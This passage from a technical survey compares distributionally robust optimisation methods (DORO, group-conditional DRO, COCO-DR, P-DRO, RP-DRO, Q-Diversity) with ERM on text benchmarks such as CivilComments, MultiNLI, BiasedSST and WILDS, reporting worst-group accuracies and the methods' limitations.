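An example can have a high loss because it comes from a neglected group or because its label is wrong. Suppose a training set of 1,000 comments contains 100 in a rare dialect and 20 with wrong labels, and a developer has to choose between two toxicity classifiers:

| Comments | Number | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 880 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rare dialect | 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
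| Wrongly labelled | 20 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Average loss | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | worst 100 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1, after dropping the top 2% | worst 98 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Classifier B is better on the dialect, but it is also more confident in its correct answers, which raises its loss on mislabelled comments. These comments are 2% of the data but 20% of the worst tenth, which is enough to give A the better CVaR. If the developer first drops the 20 highest losses, the worst cases are all dialect comments and B has the better CVaR. Dropping the highest 12% of losses would remove the dialect comments as well, and both classifiers would then score 0.2.

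Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested whether outliers cause this problem in practice. On COMPAS, a table of 5,049 training records for predicting whether people will reoffend, CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then trained an ERM model and deleted the 200 records with the highest losses, doing this five times in all. On the remaining 4,049 records, both DRO methods were accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM got slightly worse and the DRO methods much worse. Deleting high-loss records may also have removed genuine hard cases, but the label-flipping experiment does not have that weakness.

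DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) builds the deletion into training. It assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. At each step, it sorts the losses in a batch of $n$ examples, drops the largest $\epsilon n$, rounded down, and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. Because of the rounding, a batch needs at least 100 examples for $\epsilon = 0.01$ to remove anything.

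The researchers fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments five times with each method:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square DRO with DORO | 90.1 | 67.2 |

DORO improved both DRO methods, but its advantage over ERM is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for worst-group accuracy overlap (±2.5 points for ERM and ±2.1 for CVaR with DORO). ERM's worst-group accuracy is also 7 points higher here than in Liu and colleagues' comparison on the same dataset, which suggests that training details matter as much as the objective.

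There is a guarantee for DORO, though it is loose. If every group has a share of at least α and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared loss, then every group's loss on clean data is at most

$$\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon},\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}\right\},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ is the CVaR after dropping the top fraction $\epsilon$. With α = 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the second term is about $3\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is at least the average loss, the ceiling cannot be lower than three times the average loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the training algorithm as well, because it has no proof of convergence and can fail even at the simple task of estimating a mean from contaminated data.

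DORO needs no group labels in training and little extra computation, but the developer has to choose α and $\epsilon$ without knowing how many labels are wrong. The researchers used validation data with group labels to choose both values and the best epoch. They also tried several ways of choosing a model without group labels and found none satisfactory.

### Voice commands in new words

*Distributionally Robust Finetuning BERT for Covariate Drift in Spoken Language Understanding* (Broscheit, Do and Gaspers, 2022) studies voice assistants, where the groups are less obvious than those researchers defined in advance for CivilComments and MultiNLI. A voice assistant has to identify the intent of a command, such as playing music, and its slots, such as the artist's name. Users may start asking for new things or phrasing requests in new ways. When a request fails, they may rephrase it until it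 works, so user data can keep reinforcing the old distribution.

No public dataset recorded such a change, so the researchers wrote SeqDrift, a program that creates one by splitting an existing dataset differently:

1. It pools the training, validation and test data.
2. It describes each command by short word sequences. To capture what users request, it takes them from slot values, such as the artist "too poetic". To capture how users phrase requests, it replaces the values with their slot names and keeps the words around them, as in "to my PLAYLIST".
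3. It sorts the commands into 100 clusters with similar sequences, giving more weight to longer shared sequences.
4. It moves whole clusters into the test set, but skips any cluster that would give the test set too many examples of one label. If the test set should have about 50 music requests that name an artist, a cluster with 70 stays out.
5. It fills the remaining places in the test set with random commands from other clusters, then draws the training and validation sets from what is left.

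The commands do not change, and the label proportions stay nearly the same, so the shift is in the inputs. The moved clusters made up 66% to 79% of the test commands in SNIPS, a voice-assistant dataset, and 44% to 47% in TOP, another dataset of commands.

When trained with ERM, BERT's F1 score for slots was up to 5.2 points lower on the test set than on ordinary validation data. New phrasings caused this largest drop on both SNIPS and TOP, while new slot values lowered the score by 3.7 points on SNIPS and 2.7 on TOP. An unknown artist is still easy to spot after "please play", but an unfamiliar phrase removes that clue. Intent accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points on these datasets.

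The experiments compared DRO methods on SNIPS and TOP in eight scenarios each. The shift was in either slot values or phrasing. A full shift left none of the moved clusters in the training data. A partial shift left a tenth of each moved cluster, and these examples made up 2% to 3% of the training data. The validation data resembled either the training data or the shifted test data. Each result is the average of four models, from two settings with two random seeds each.

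Topic CVaR, group DRO and a new variant called top-k-group used the SeqDrift clusters as oracle groups. Top-k-group averages the highest losses within each cluster and trains on the cluster with the highest average. The scores are the mean of slot F1 and intent accuracy, averaged over the eight scenarios.

| Method | Groups | Scenarios better than ERM (of 16) | Scenarios worse | SNIPS | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
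| Top-k-group | Oracle | 9 | 0 | 96.7 | 92.5 |
| Top-k | None | 7 | 0 | 96.6 | 92.5 |
| Top-k-autoencoder, hard groups | Inferred | 5 | 1 | 96.7 | 92.5 |
| Top-k-autoencoder, soft groups | Inferred | 3 | 6 | 96.5 | 91.9 |
| Topic CVaR | Oracle | 1 | 6 | 96.4 | 92.1 |
| Group DRO | Oracle | 1 | 11 | 96.2 | 91.8 |
| ERM | None | | | 96.4 | 92.3 |

The counts include only statistically significant differences, but the test allowed up to an 18.5% chance of a false positive in each scenario, or about three in 16. Chance would not explain top-k's seven wins and no losses, but its gains over ERM are only about 0.2 points. On SNIPS, top-k lowered the rate of slot and intent errors from 6.6% to 6.3%.

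Group DRO and topic CVaR did poorly even though they had the true clusters. Broscheit and colleagues suspect overfitting, because some clusters have only ten examples, all with similar wording. Their group DRO also samples small groups more often, so with 100 equally sampled clusters and 10,000 training commands, each command in a cluster of ten would appear about ten times per epoch. Another possible cause is that both methods rely on running averages of past losses, and the top-k methods do not.

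DRO theory does not explain why top-k worked. Under a full shift, the test clusters are absent from training, so no re-weighting of whole clusters can produce them. Yet on SNIPS, top-k beat ERM in three of four scenarios with a full shift and in only one of four with a partial shift. ERM gained more than most DRO methods from the test-cluster examples left in training under a partial shift. Validation data resembling the test set also helped ERM catch up, reducing top-k's wins on SNIPS from three of four scenarios to one.

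The autoencoder variant tries to discover the groups during training. For each batch of 32 commands:

1. A small network takes BERT's representation of each command and turns it into probabilities over 128, 256 or 512 hidden groups.
2. The network learns to reconstruct the representation from these probabilities, with an extra term that discourages it from putting every command in the same group.
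3. The program weights each command's loss by its group probabilities, or assigns the command to its likeliest group in the "hard" version.
4. It averages the $k$ highest losses in each group and trains BERT on the group with the highest average.

The hard version did about as well as top-k on average but was less consistent, and it has four settings to tune, while top-k has one. When there are more hidden groups than commands in a batch, many groups may hold a single command, and the method then comes close to training on the hardest individual examples. RobustDebias, the method for reducing stereotypes described earlier, has a similar design with six hidden groups.

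Top-k needs no group labels, only a choice of $k$, and the best values were mostly between 2 and 8. All the scores come from shifted test sets, so they do not show whether Top-k lowers performance on unshifted data.

### Groups that cut across the shortcut

Developers often have rough groups, such as data sources or clusters, that do not line up with the shortcut a classifier uses. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues show that group DRO can then be powerless. Here is their example in the terms of MultiNLI, simplified to two labels:

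| Sentence pairs | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No negation, not a contradiction | 25 | 50 |
| No negation, contradiction | 25 | 0 |
| Negation, not a contradiction | 0 | 25 |
| Negation, contradiction | 50 | 25 |

In Group 1, all pairs with negation are contradictions, compared with half of those without. In Group 2, half of the pairs with negation are contradictions, compared with none of those without. The difference is 50 percentage points in both groups and in every mixture of them, so no choice of group weights removes the shortcut. Tripling the weight of the 25 examples in each group that go against the shortcut would remove it.

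Group-conditional DRO therefore re-weights both the groups and the examples within them. If $p(g)$ is a group's share of the training data, $n_g$ its size and $N$ the total number of examples, the uncertainty set is

$$q(g) \le \frac{p(g)}{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{N} \le q(x,y \mid g) \le \frac{1}{\beta n_g}.$$

The lower limit keeps every example in training and reduces the emphasis on large groups. With $\beta = 0.2$ and 1,000 examples, the method gives the maximum weight to the hardest 18% of a group of 100, but only the hardest 11% of a group of 500. It updates the group weights at every step and the example weights about once per epoch, since sorting all the losses more often would be slow and unstable.

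The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. For MultiNLI, they built three groups designed to conflict with each other. For tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, they used four dialect groups, and then eight clusters found by running K-means on sentence representations. The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. The worst group is always one of the proper combinations of attribute and label.

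| Groups in training | ERM | Group DRO | Group-conditional DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, conflicting groups | 70.8 / 86.2 | 69.7 / 85.0 | 75.3 / 84.8 |
| Tweets, four dialects | 34.3 / 79.7 | 35.2 / 79.6 | 48.4 / 72.0 |
| Tweets, eight clusters | 34.3 / 79.7 | 32.8 / 80.5 | 45.1 / 70.7 |

Group DRO was no better than ERM with any of these groups, although with the correct ones it reached 77.9% on MultiNLI and 56.0% on the tweets. Group-conditional DRO recovered more than half of that gain. On the tweets, it lowered average accuracy by 8 to 9 points, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 7 points between runs. The developer has to tune α and β. The experiments used the correct groups in the validation data for this, so even the clustering experiment depended on some group labels.

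Finding the right groups is easier when the shortcut is simple. Park and colleagues tested a group-inference algorithm on digits with misleading colours, and its groups matched the true ones more than 95% of the time. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava reused small programs that a language model had written to detect shortcuts. They used each program to group the training examples by label and by whether they contain the pattern, then retrained only the classifier's last layer on groups of equal size. On CivilComments, this reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy, the same as with hand-labelled demographic groups. It improved accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set where overlapping words mislead classifiers. The method balances groups rather than applying DRO, but the groups are readable, so a developer can check them before using them with either approach.

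### Clusters of search queries

Clusters are also used in dense retrieval, where a model turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks documents by how well their vectors match the query's. Developers often train such a model on web searches and then use it on material such as medical papers, for which they have no example queries. In *COCO-DR*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2022) trained on MS MARCO, a set of web queries, and tested on the 18 tasks of the BEIR benchmark.

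They handled documents and queries separately. The documents are available in advance, since a search system has to index them, so the researchers continued pretraining BERT on them, which is domain adaptation. For the unknown queries, they sorted the web queries into 50 clusters and re-weighted the clusters while fine-tuning. The weight of cluster $i$ has two factors. One is its loss $\ell_i$ to the power 0.25, so a cluster with twice the loss gets only 1.19 times the weight. The other, $\omega_i$, changes at each step:

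$$\omega_i^{\text{new}} \propto \omega_i^{\text{old}} \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j (\ell_i \ell_j)^{0.25}\; \nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla \ell_j\right)$$

The product of gradients is large when a training step that helps cluster $i$ also helps cluster $j$. The method therefore gives more weight to clusters whose improvement benefits the others, whereas group DRO moves weight to the worst group whether or not that helps other groups. The setting $\tau$ controls how quickly the weights change.

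The complete system averaged 0.462 on the BEIR tasks, where the quality of the top ten results is scored from 0 to 1. It scored 0.457 without the re-weighting and 0.447 without the extra pretraining. Pretraining on the target documents therefore improved the score about three times as much as re-weighting for robustness to unknown queries. Each part took about 1.5 days to train on eight graphics processors.

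The re-weighting seems to help when the web queries include something similar to the test queries. It improved results for "how long can the coronavirus live outside the body" and for the nearest web query, "how long does hep c live outside body". Across tasks, larger gains on the nearest web clusters accompanied larger gains on BEIR. Yu and colleagues say that no theory connects robustness on rare training clusters with accuracy on new tasks. Using too many clusters hurt results, because some resembled none of the test tasks. The method needs no group labels, but the developer has to choose the number of clusters, $\tau$ and the power of the loss.

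*Task-level Distributionally Robust Optimization for Large Language Model-based Dense Retrieval* (2024) notes that earlier DRO for retrieval used small BERT models, with clusters of a single dataset as the groups. It applies DRO to large language models trained on many datasets and treats each retrieval task as a group.

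## Learning the worst-case distribution with a second network, 2021 to 2022

Methods that weight examples by their loss can upweight any hard example, including mislabelled ones, while group DRO protects only predefined groups. In 2021, Michel and colleagues proposed an uncertainty set between these extremes. They trained a second neural network alongside the classifier to represent the worst-case distribution, so the set contains only distributions that this network can express. They call this network the adversary because it learns to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier learns to lower it.

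The adversary has to compute an example's weight from its text and label, so similar examples tend to get similar weights. It can use a simple rule to raise the weight of every positive review that contains a certain word, but to raise the weight of 40 mislabelled reviews with nothing else in common, it would have to memorise them. This restriction is loose, since a large network can memorise a whole dataset if it trains for long enough.

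### A sentiment task with a planted shortcut

To test the idea, Michel and colleagues built BiasedSST from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They added "so ,", which doesn't change the sentiment, to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. Splitting the reviews by label and by whether they start with "so ," gives four groups. Positive reviews with "so ,", one of the two rare groups, make up about 2.5% of the training data.

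A classifier that checks for "so ," and ignores the rest of the review would be right on 95% of reviews but wrong on every review in the two rare groups. A small recurrent network trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 95.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 2.2%, so it had learned little beyond the shortcut.

### A language model as the adversary

In the first version of the method, parametric DRO (P-DRO), the adversary is a generative language model, a small Transformer similar to GPT-2. A marker for the label precedes each sentence, so the model gives a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to every pairing of text and label. The objective is

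$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\psi:\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi \| p)\, \le\, \kappa} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_\psi}\left[\ell_\theta(x,y)\right],$$

where $p$ is the training distribution and $\kappa$ limits how far the adversary can move from it. The simplest way to train is to update both networks at every step, but nothing guarantees that this settles down. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) places P-DRO in a class of games with a hidden convex structure, though only under suitable regularisation. When Michel and colleagues tried the game without any KL limit on a toy problem, with 10,000 points in two groups of very unequal size, it diverged every time. They changed the method in several ways to make it work.

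One problem is that a classifier trained on the adversary's own text learns from nonsense whenever the language model writes nonsense. The classifier therefore keeps training on real examples, each with the weight

$$\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)},$$

where $q_{\psi_0}$ is the same language model before the game starts, already fitted to the training data. If a review's log probability rises from −40 to −39, its weight rises from 1 to 2.7. All weights start at 1, so the first step is the same as in ERM. These importance weights also mean that the classifier never sees a sentence from outside the training data, although a language model could write one.

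The weights made the language model's quality much less important. Michel and colleagues replaced the Transformer, which had a perplexity of 50 on BiasedSST, with a small recurrent network that had a perplexity of 227. Worst-group accuracy was 43.7% with the recurrent network and 35.0% with the Transformer.

Enforcing the KL limit exactly is also intractable, because it would mean moving the language model back inside the limit after every update. They therefore replaced the limit with a penalty of fixed strength $\tau$. The ideal adversary then gives each example a probability proportional to $p(x,y)\,e^{\ell_\theta(x,y)/\tau}$, the same exponential weighting as in an ordinary KL ball.

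Moving the language model towards this ideal distribution $q^*$ by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi \| q^*)$ requires sampling text from the model, which gives very noisy gradients. Michel and colleagues reversed the divergence and minimised $\mathrm{KL}(q^* \| q_\psi)$, which amounts to minimising

$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{\ell_\theta(x,y)/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\right].$$

The adversary therefore trains like any other language model on the real training text, except that examples with high losses count for more. $Z$ is the average of the exponential weights, estimated from the last $k$ batches. Michel and colleagues call the reversal a rather crude approximation because the two directions can favour different distributions.

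On the toy problem, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 49.8%. The game with an explicit KL limit reached 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points over ten runs. With the penalty and the reversed divergence, it reached 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

In practice, $\tau$ may not control the size of the uncertainty set. At their usual value of 0.01, an example whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's should get $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight. A language model taking small steps cannot get near such extreme weights, so its learning rate, rather than $\tau$, probably keeps the adversary close to the data. Their tests on BiasedSST fit this explanation. Worst-group validation accuracy stayed between 40% and 45% for $\tau$ between 0.001 and 0.1, but making the learning rate ten times larger or smaller cut it from 45% to 26% or 29%.

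### Deciding when to stop

Developers usually stop training when average performance on validation data stops improving. On BiasedSST, stopping this way gave P-DRO checkpoints with 0% worst-group validation accuracy, because the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data.

The minmax stopping rule reuses the adversaries from training. The program saves the adversary's weights on the validation examples at regular intervals, computes every classifier checkpoint's loss under every saved set of weights, and keeps the checkpoint whose highest loss is lowest. With two checkpoints, for example, the losses might be:

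| Checkpoint | Equal weights | Weights after epoch 1 | Weights after epoch 2 | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Epoch 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The ordinary rule picks the first checkpoint and the minmax rule picks the second. Since the penalty no longer guarantees a KL limit, the minmax rule also discards any adversary whose estimated KL divergence from the data exceeds log 10, the value for an adversary that spreads all its weight evenly over a tenth of the data. To save memory, a greedy version of the rule stores only the best classifier so far.

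In a separate run on BiasedSST, the greedy rule gave a worst-group validation accuracy of 32%, compared with 51% when Michel and colleagues chose the checkpoint using the true group labels. They also used the rule to compare settings, pooling the adversaries from all the runs. The benefit there was smaller, with 36% compared with 31% when choosing by average accuracy, and standard deviations were about 12 points.

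### Modelling the likelihood ratio directly

P-DRO needs a model that can compute the exact probability of a whole text, which means computing probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, but the classifier uses only the ratio of two such probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) therefore trains a network to output the ratio directly, a method called RP-DRO (ratio-based P-DRO).

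The expected loss under any re-weighted distribution $q$ equals the expected loss under $p$ with each example's loss multiplied by $r(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y)$, so the adversary can now be any network that outputs one number for an example and its label. For BiasedSST, the adversary had the same architecture as the classifier.

The ratios must average 1 over the training data, or the adversary could raise the loss simply by doubling every weight. Checking this over the whole dataset at each step would be too slow, so the program normalises within each batch. If the adversary's outputs for a batch of $n$ examples are $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the weight of example $i$ is

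$$w_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_n}},$$

and the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_\psi \; \sum_{i} w_i\, \ell_\theta(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \tau \sum_{i} w_i \log w_i.$$

The second sum is the KL penalty, up to a constant, and grows as the weight concentrates on fewer examples. Suppose a batch of four has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5, and the adversary outputs 0, 0, 0 and 2. The first three examples get weights of 0.10 each and the last gets 0.71. The weighted loss is 1.14, compared with an unweighted average of 0.58.

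The method adds one setting, the penalty strength $\tau$, while P-DRO adds three (the adversary's learning rate, $\tau$ and $k$). Michel and colleagues also tried penalising batches whose ratios did not average 1, but this added another setting and gave slightly worse results.

The drawback of normalising by batch is that an example's weight depends on the other examples in the batch. If the adversary upweights 5% of the training data, 66% of batches of eight will contain none of those examples, and the ordinary examples in these batches will share the full weight. With batches of 64, the figure is 4%. Worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST was 37.5% with batches of four and 44.2% with batches of 64.

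### Results on reviews and tweets

Michel and colleagues also used two collections of tweets for detecting toxic language. DWMW17 has about 25,000 tweets, of which 6% are hate speech, 76% offensive and 18% neither. FDCL18 has about 100,000, labelled as hateful (5%), abusive (27%), normal (54%) or spam (14%). Toxic labels in such data correlate with markers of minority dialects, and classifiers trained on the data amplify the correlation.

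Neither dataset records the writer's dialect, so the researchers inferred it with an automatic classifier that sorts tweets into White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other English. Its output correlates strongly with self-reported race but may not match the actual groups. Dialect and toxicity label together give 12 groups for DWMW17 and 16 for FDCL18. The researchers merged all groups with fewer than 100 test tweets into one, so failures on the smallest groups may not show up in the worst-group figures.

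The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds, with standard deviations for the worst group. For FDCL18, the classifier was BERT and RP-DRO's adversary was a smaller version of BERT. Only the last method in the table used group labels.

| Method | BiasedSST, worst group | BiasedSST, average | FDCL18, worst group | FDCL18, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 95.1 | 19.6 ± 7.0 | 81.6 |
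| KL ball | 28.1 ± 2.2 | 92.5 | 17.5 ± 6.4 | 81.2 |
| P-DRO | 35.0 ± 9.4 | 84.2 | 30.3 ± 10.1 | 79.9 |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 ± 7.3 | 86.6 | 53.5 ± 1.7 | 76.6 |
| Group DRO, oracle groups | 67.7 ± 3.0 | 77.9 | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 72.4 |

RP-DRO almost matched group DRO on FDCL18 and lost less average accuracy. P-DRO's gain on FDCL18 is about the size of its standard deviation, so a developer who trains it once could easily see no improvement. RP-DRO lowered average accuracy by 8.5 points on BiasedSST and 4.9 on FDCL18. Much of the loss on BiasedSST is unavoidable, because ERM's average depended on a shortcut that a robust classifier has to give up.

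On DWMW17, P-DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 69.1% (standard deviation 1.7 points), while group DRO reached 74.5%. Average accuracy was 69.4% for ERM and 69.7% for P-DRO. These averages are hard to interpret because labelling every tweet offensive would score 76% if the test set has the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

Michel and colleagues ran the toxicity tests again with group labels in the validation data only, using them to choose checkpoints and settings. On FDCL18, this raised ERM from 19.6% to 34.1%, above the 30.3% that P-DRO reached without labels, and raised P-DRO to 47.6%. On DWMW17, ERM stayed at 53.2% and P-DRO fell to 63.1%, perhaps because the smallest validation groups are too small to guide the choice. RP-DRO's 53.5% on FDCL18 is a stronger result than P-DRO's 47.6% because it needed no group labels.

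In a smaller experiment on BiasedSST that varied the batch size for RP-DRO, the researchers also ran ERM with batches of 64. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 2.2% in the main experiment, and its average accuracy was 92.4%. RP-DRO's advantage in worst-group accuracy was 11 points instead of 48. The paper does not explain the difference, but a different way of choosing the checkpoint could account for it.

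Both methods assume that the test distribution is a re-weighting of the training distribution that the adversary can represent. Neither needs group labels, but both train a second network alongside the classifier, which Michel and colleagues name as the main downside of RP-DRO. P-DRO also requires fitting its language model beforehand.

### Why the adversary should not be too good

If RP-DRO's adversary could output any values, the optimum would be $f = \ell/\tau$, which is the exponential weighting of a KL ball. A perfect adversary would therefore give the same results as the KL ball, which did much worse than RP-DRO. Michel and colleagues suspected that the adversary helps because it never reaches this optimum. On a toy problem, they gave it extra training steps between classifier updates. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and it fell faster for larger adversaries.

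The examples that the adversary weighted most on BiasedSST support this. After one epoch, the ten validation reviews with the highest weights were all positive reviews beginning with "so". Such reviews made up 26% of the most heavily weighted tenth of reviews, but only 9% of the tenth with the highest losses. The highest-loss reviews were often just hard to judge, such as one labelled negative that described "an absurdist comedy about alienation, separation and loss".

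The researchers then replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones. RP-DRO lost about 5 points of average accuracy, while the methods that weight examples by loss alone lost about 20. Michel adds in the thesis that the noise did seem to reduce RP-DRO's worst-group accuracy.

These improvements are empirical, because the DRO bound on the test loss holds for the true maximum over the uncertainty set, and a deliberately unfinished search gives a lower value. The unfinished search also makes the uncertainty set depend partly on learning rates and network sizes. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) restricts the adversary explicitly by limiting its complexity. In its simulation, an adversary that could use only a few input features raised the weight of minority examples but not of mislabelled ones, because no simple rule picks those out.

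### Learning groups instead of weights

A developer cannot tell from weights on single examples which pattern the classifier is getting wrong. In *AGRO*, Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) instead trained the second network to sort examples into the groups that make the worst-group loss as high as possible. People who inspected these groups found shortcuts that were not on the usual lists, such as a link between antonyms and the contradiction label in MultiNLI. On four benchmark datasets, worst-group performance was 8% higher on average than with earlier methods of discovering groups.

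Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, also learned groups, and changed the training examples themselves. Their method, Q-Diversity, has three parts:

- A group assigner, which is a second classifier, labels each training example as belonging to the majority (where the shortcut works) or the minority. It learns from the main classifier's group losses as training goes on.
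- A penalty keeps the mixture of labels in each group close to that of the whole dataset. Otherwise the assigner could simply put positive reviews in one group and negative reviews in the other.
- The program creates new examples by blending pairs of training examples and their labels. At least one of each pair comes from the minority, and in a mixed pair the minority example gets the larger share.

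Q-Diversity uses blending because re-weighting cannot add new minority examples. When Wu and colleagues removed the blending, worst-group accuracy fell significantly on both datasets where they tried this.

Q-Diversity, with no group labels in the training or validation data, reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% on MultiNLI and 73.5% on CivilComments. Group DRO with the true groups reached 76.6% and 69.1%. Removing group labels from the validation data lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 7.5 points for ERM and 8.2 points for JTT.

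Wu and colleagues also report 68.2% worst-group and 95.9% average accuracy on BiasedSST. An average that high means the classifier is right at least 96% of the time when "so ," points to the correct label, so it probably still relies partly on the shortcut. The comparison with other methods is also unreliable. Its figures for CVaR and JTT are identical to those that Michel and colleagues reported for the KL ball and P-DRO, which suggests that two rows are mislabelled. The comparison also omits RP-DRO.

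Wu and colleagues also tested their classifiers on datasets from other sources, which is more relevant to unknown test text. On average, Q-Diversity was 4.5 points more accurate than ERM across seven test sets for natural language inference and 0.9 points more accurate across seven for sentiment, including tweets and Yelp reviews. On the sentiment sets, JTT was 12.7 points less accurate than ERM on average. Q-Diversity needs no group labels, but it trains a second network, and its accuracy was sensitive to an added setting for the blending.

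### Text that the training data lack

P-DRO and RP-DRO re-weight the training data, so they cannot cover kinds of text that are missing from it. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, criticise both methods for this and instead use a generative model to produce the worst-case data. They keep that data realistic by limiting the model's error in reconstructing the training data. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that such adversaries still need training data or access to a model's internal probabilities, and propose a version that needs only samples from a generator.

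Wen and Yang tested their method on predicting numerical series and classifying images, not on text. On text, it would face the problem that led Michel and colleagues to use importance weights. Each generated sentence would also need a correct label, because a wrong label from the adversary raises the classifier's loss just as a correctly labelled hard example does.

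## DRO against simpler methods on shared benchmarks, 2021 onwards

Most of the results so far come from teams testing their own methods. Each team chose its own text encoder, data split and amount of tuning, and these choices strongly affect the results. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments ranges from 56% to 65% across papers, a difference as large as many of the gains from new methods. From 2021, several teams compared DRO with simpler alternatives under common conditions. Group DRO kept a clear lead on MultiNLI, but on the other text datasets a simpler method usually did as well.

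### Toxic comments and Amazon reviews in WILDS

CivilComments, one of the text datasets in WILDS, tests pure subpopulation shift, because every kind of comment in the test set also occurs in training. Koh and colleagues split the comments by article into 269,038 for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or White).

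Combining each identity with the toxic and harmless labels gives 16 overlapping groups, based on whom a comment mentions rather than who wrote it. Splitting by label matters because a classifier could be equally accurate on comments about Christians and comments about Muslims, yet miss abuse in the comments about Christians and flag harmless remarks about Muslims.

The second dataset also tests on new users. The classifier predicts the star rating of an Amazon review, from 1 to 5, from its text. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people. The test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people, and the validation set has 100,050 by another 1,334. Koh and colleagues ranked the reviewers by the model's accuracy on their reviews and reported the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. They also kept 46,950 test reviews by 626 of the training reviewers, which lets researchers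 separate the effect of new users from ordinary differences between users.

The model for both datasets was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Label balancing in the table means drawing every label equally often. The DRO groups on CivilComments were the four combinations of whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Black people, and on Amazon each reviewer was a group. All figures are accuracies in percent.

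| Method | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon, new reviewers, average | Amazon, new reviewers, 10th percentile | Amazon, familiar reviewers, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2 | 56.0 | 71.9 | 53.8 | 57.3 |
| Label balancing | 89.8 | 69.2 | 68.6 | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 55.8 |

On CivilComments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points, but label balancing raised it by 13 without identity labels in training. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, and ERM was weakest on toxic comments, with 57% accuracy on those that mention other religions. Balancing the labels corrects most of this weakness.

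Large differences between identities remained. A group DRO model with two groups, toxic and harmless, correctly classified 93% of the harmless comments that mention Christians but 72% of those that mention Black people. Adding mentions of Black people to the group definition slightly improved accuracy on those comments but reduced it on others, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people. The differences may arise because labels are noisier for some identities. Koh and colleagues could not check this by training a separate model for each identity, because some identities have too few comments. Those that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

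On Amazon, ERM's accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance variation alone would give a 10th percentile of 65.4%, compared with the observed 53.8%. Most of this gap also exists for reviewers seen in training, so new reviewers explain only a small part of it.

Group DRO did not help with either kind of reviewer. Its half-point deficit on new reviewers means little, because each person has only 75 test reviews, so one review is worth 1.3 points. Its result on familiar reviewers counts more against it, because those people are in the uncertainty set. One possible cause is that some people's ratings are hard to predict from their reviews. Group DRO would keep adding weight to these reviewers, although no model could do well on them. Oren and colleagues designed the baselined loss for this kind of problem.

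Group DRO scored below ERM on all the other WILDS datasets, though some of the differences are within the noise. In one of these datasets, which is close to language modelling, a model predicts the next token of a Python program and is tested on repositories it has not seen. Group DRO predicted class and method names less accurately than ERM, both in new repositories (65.9% against 67.9%) and in familiar ones (70.8% against 75.4%).

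All nine datasets involve unseen domains, which the DRO guarantee does not cover. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark* (2021) tested methods that also learn from unlabelled data, and they had limited success too.

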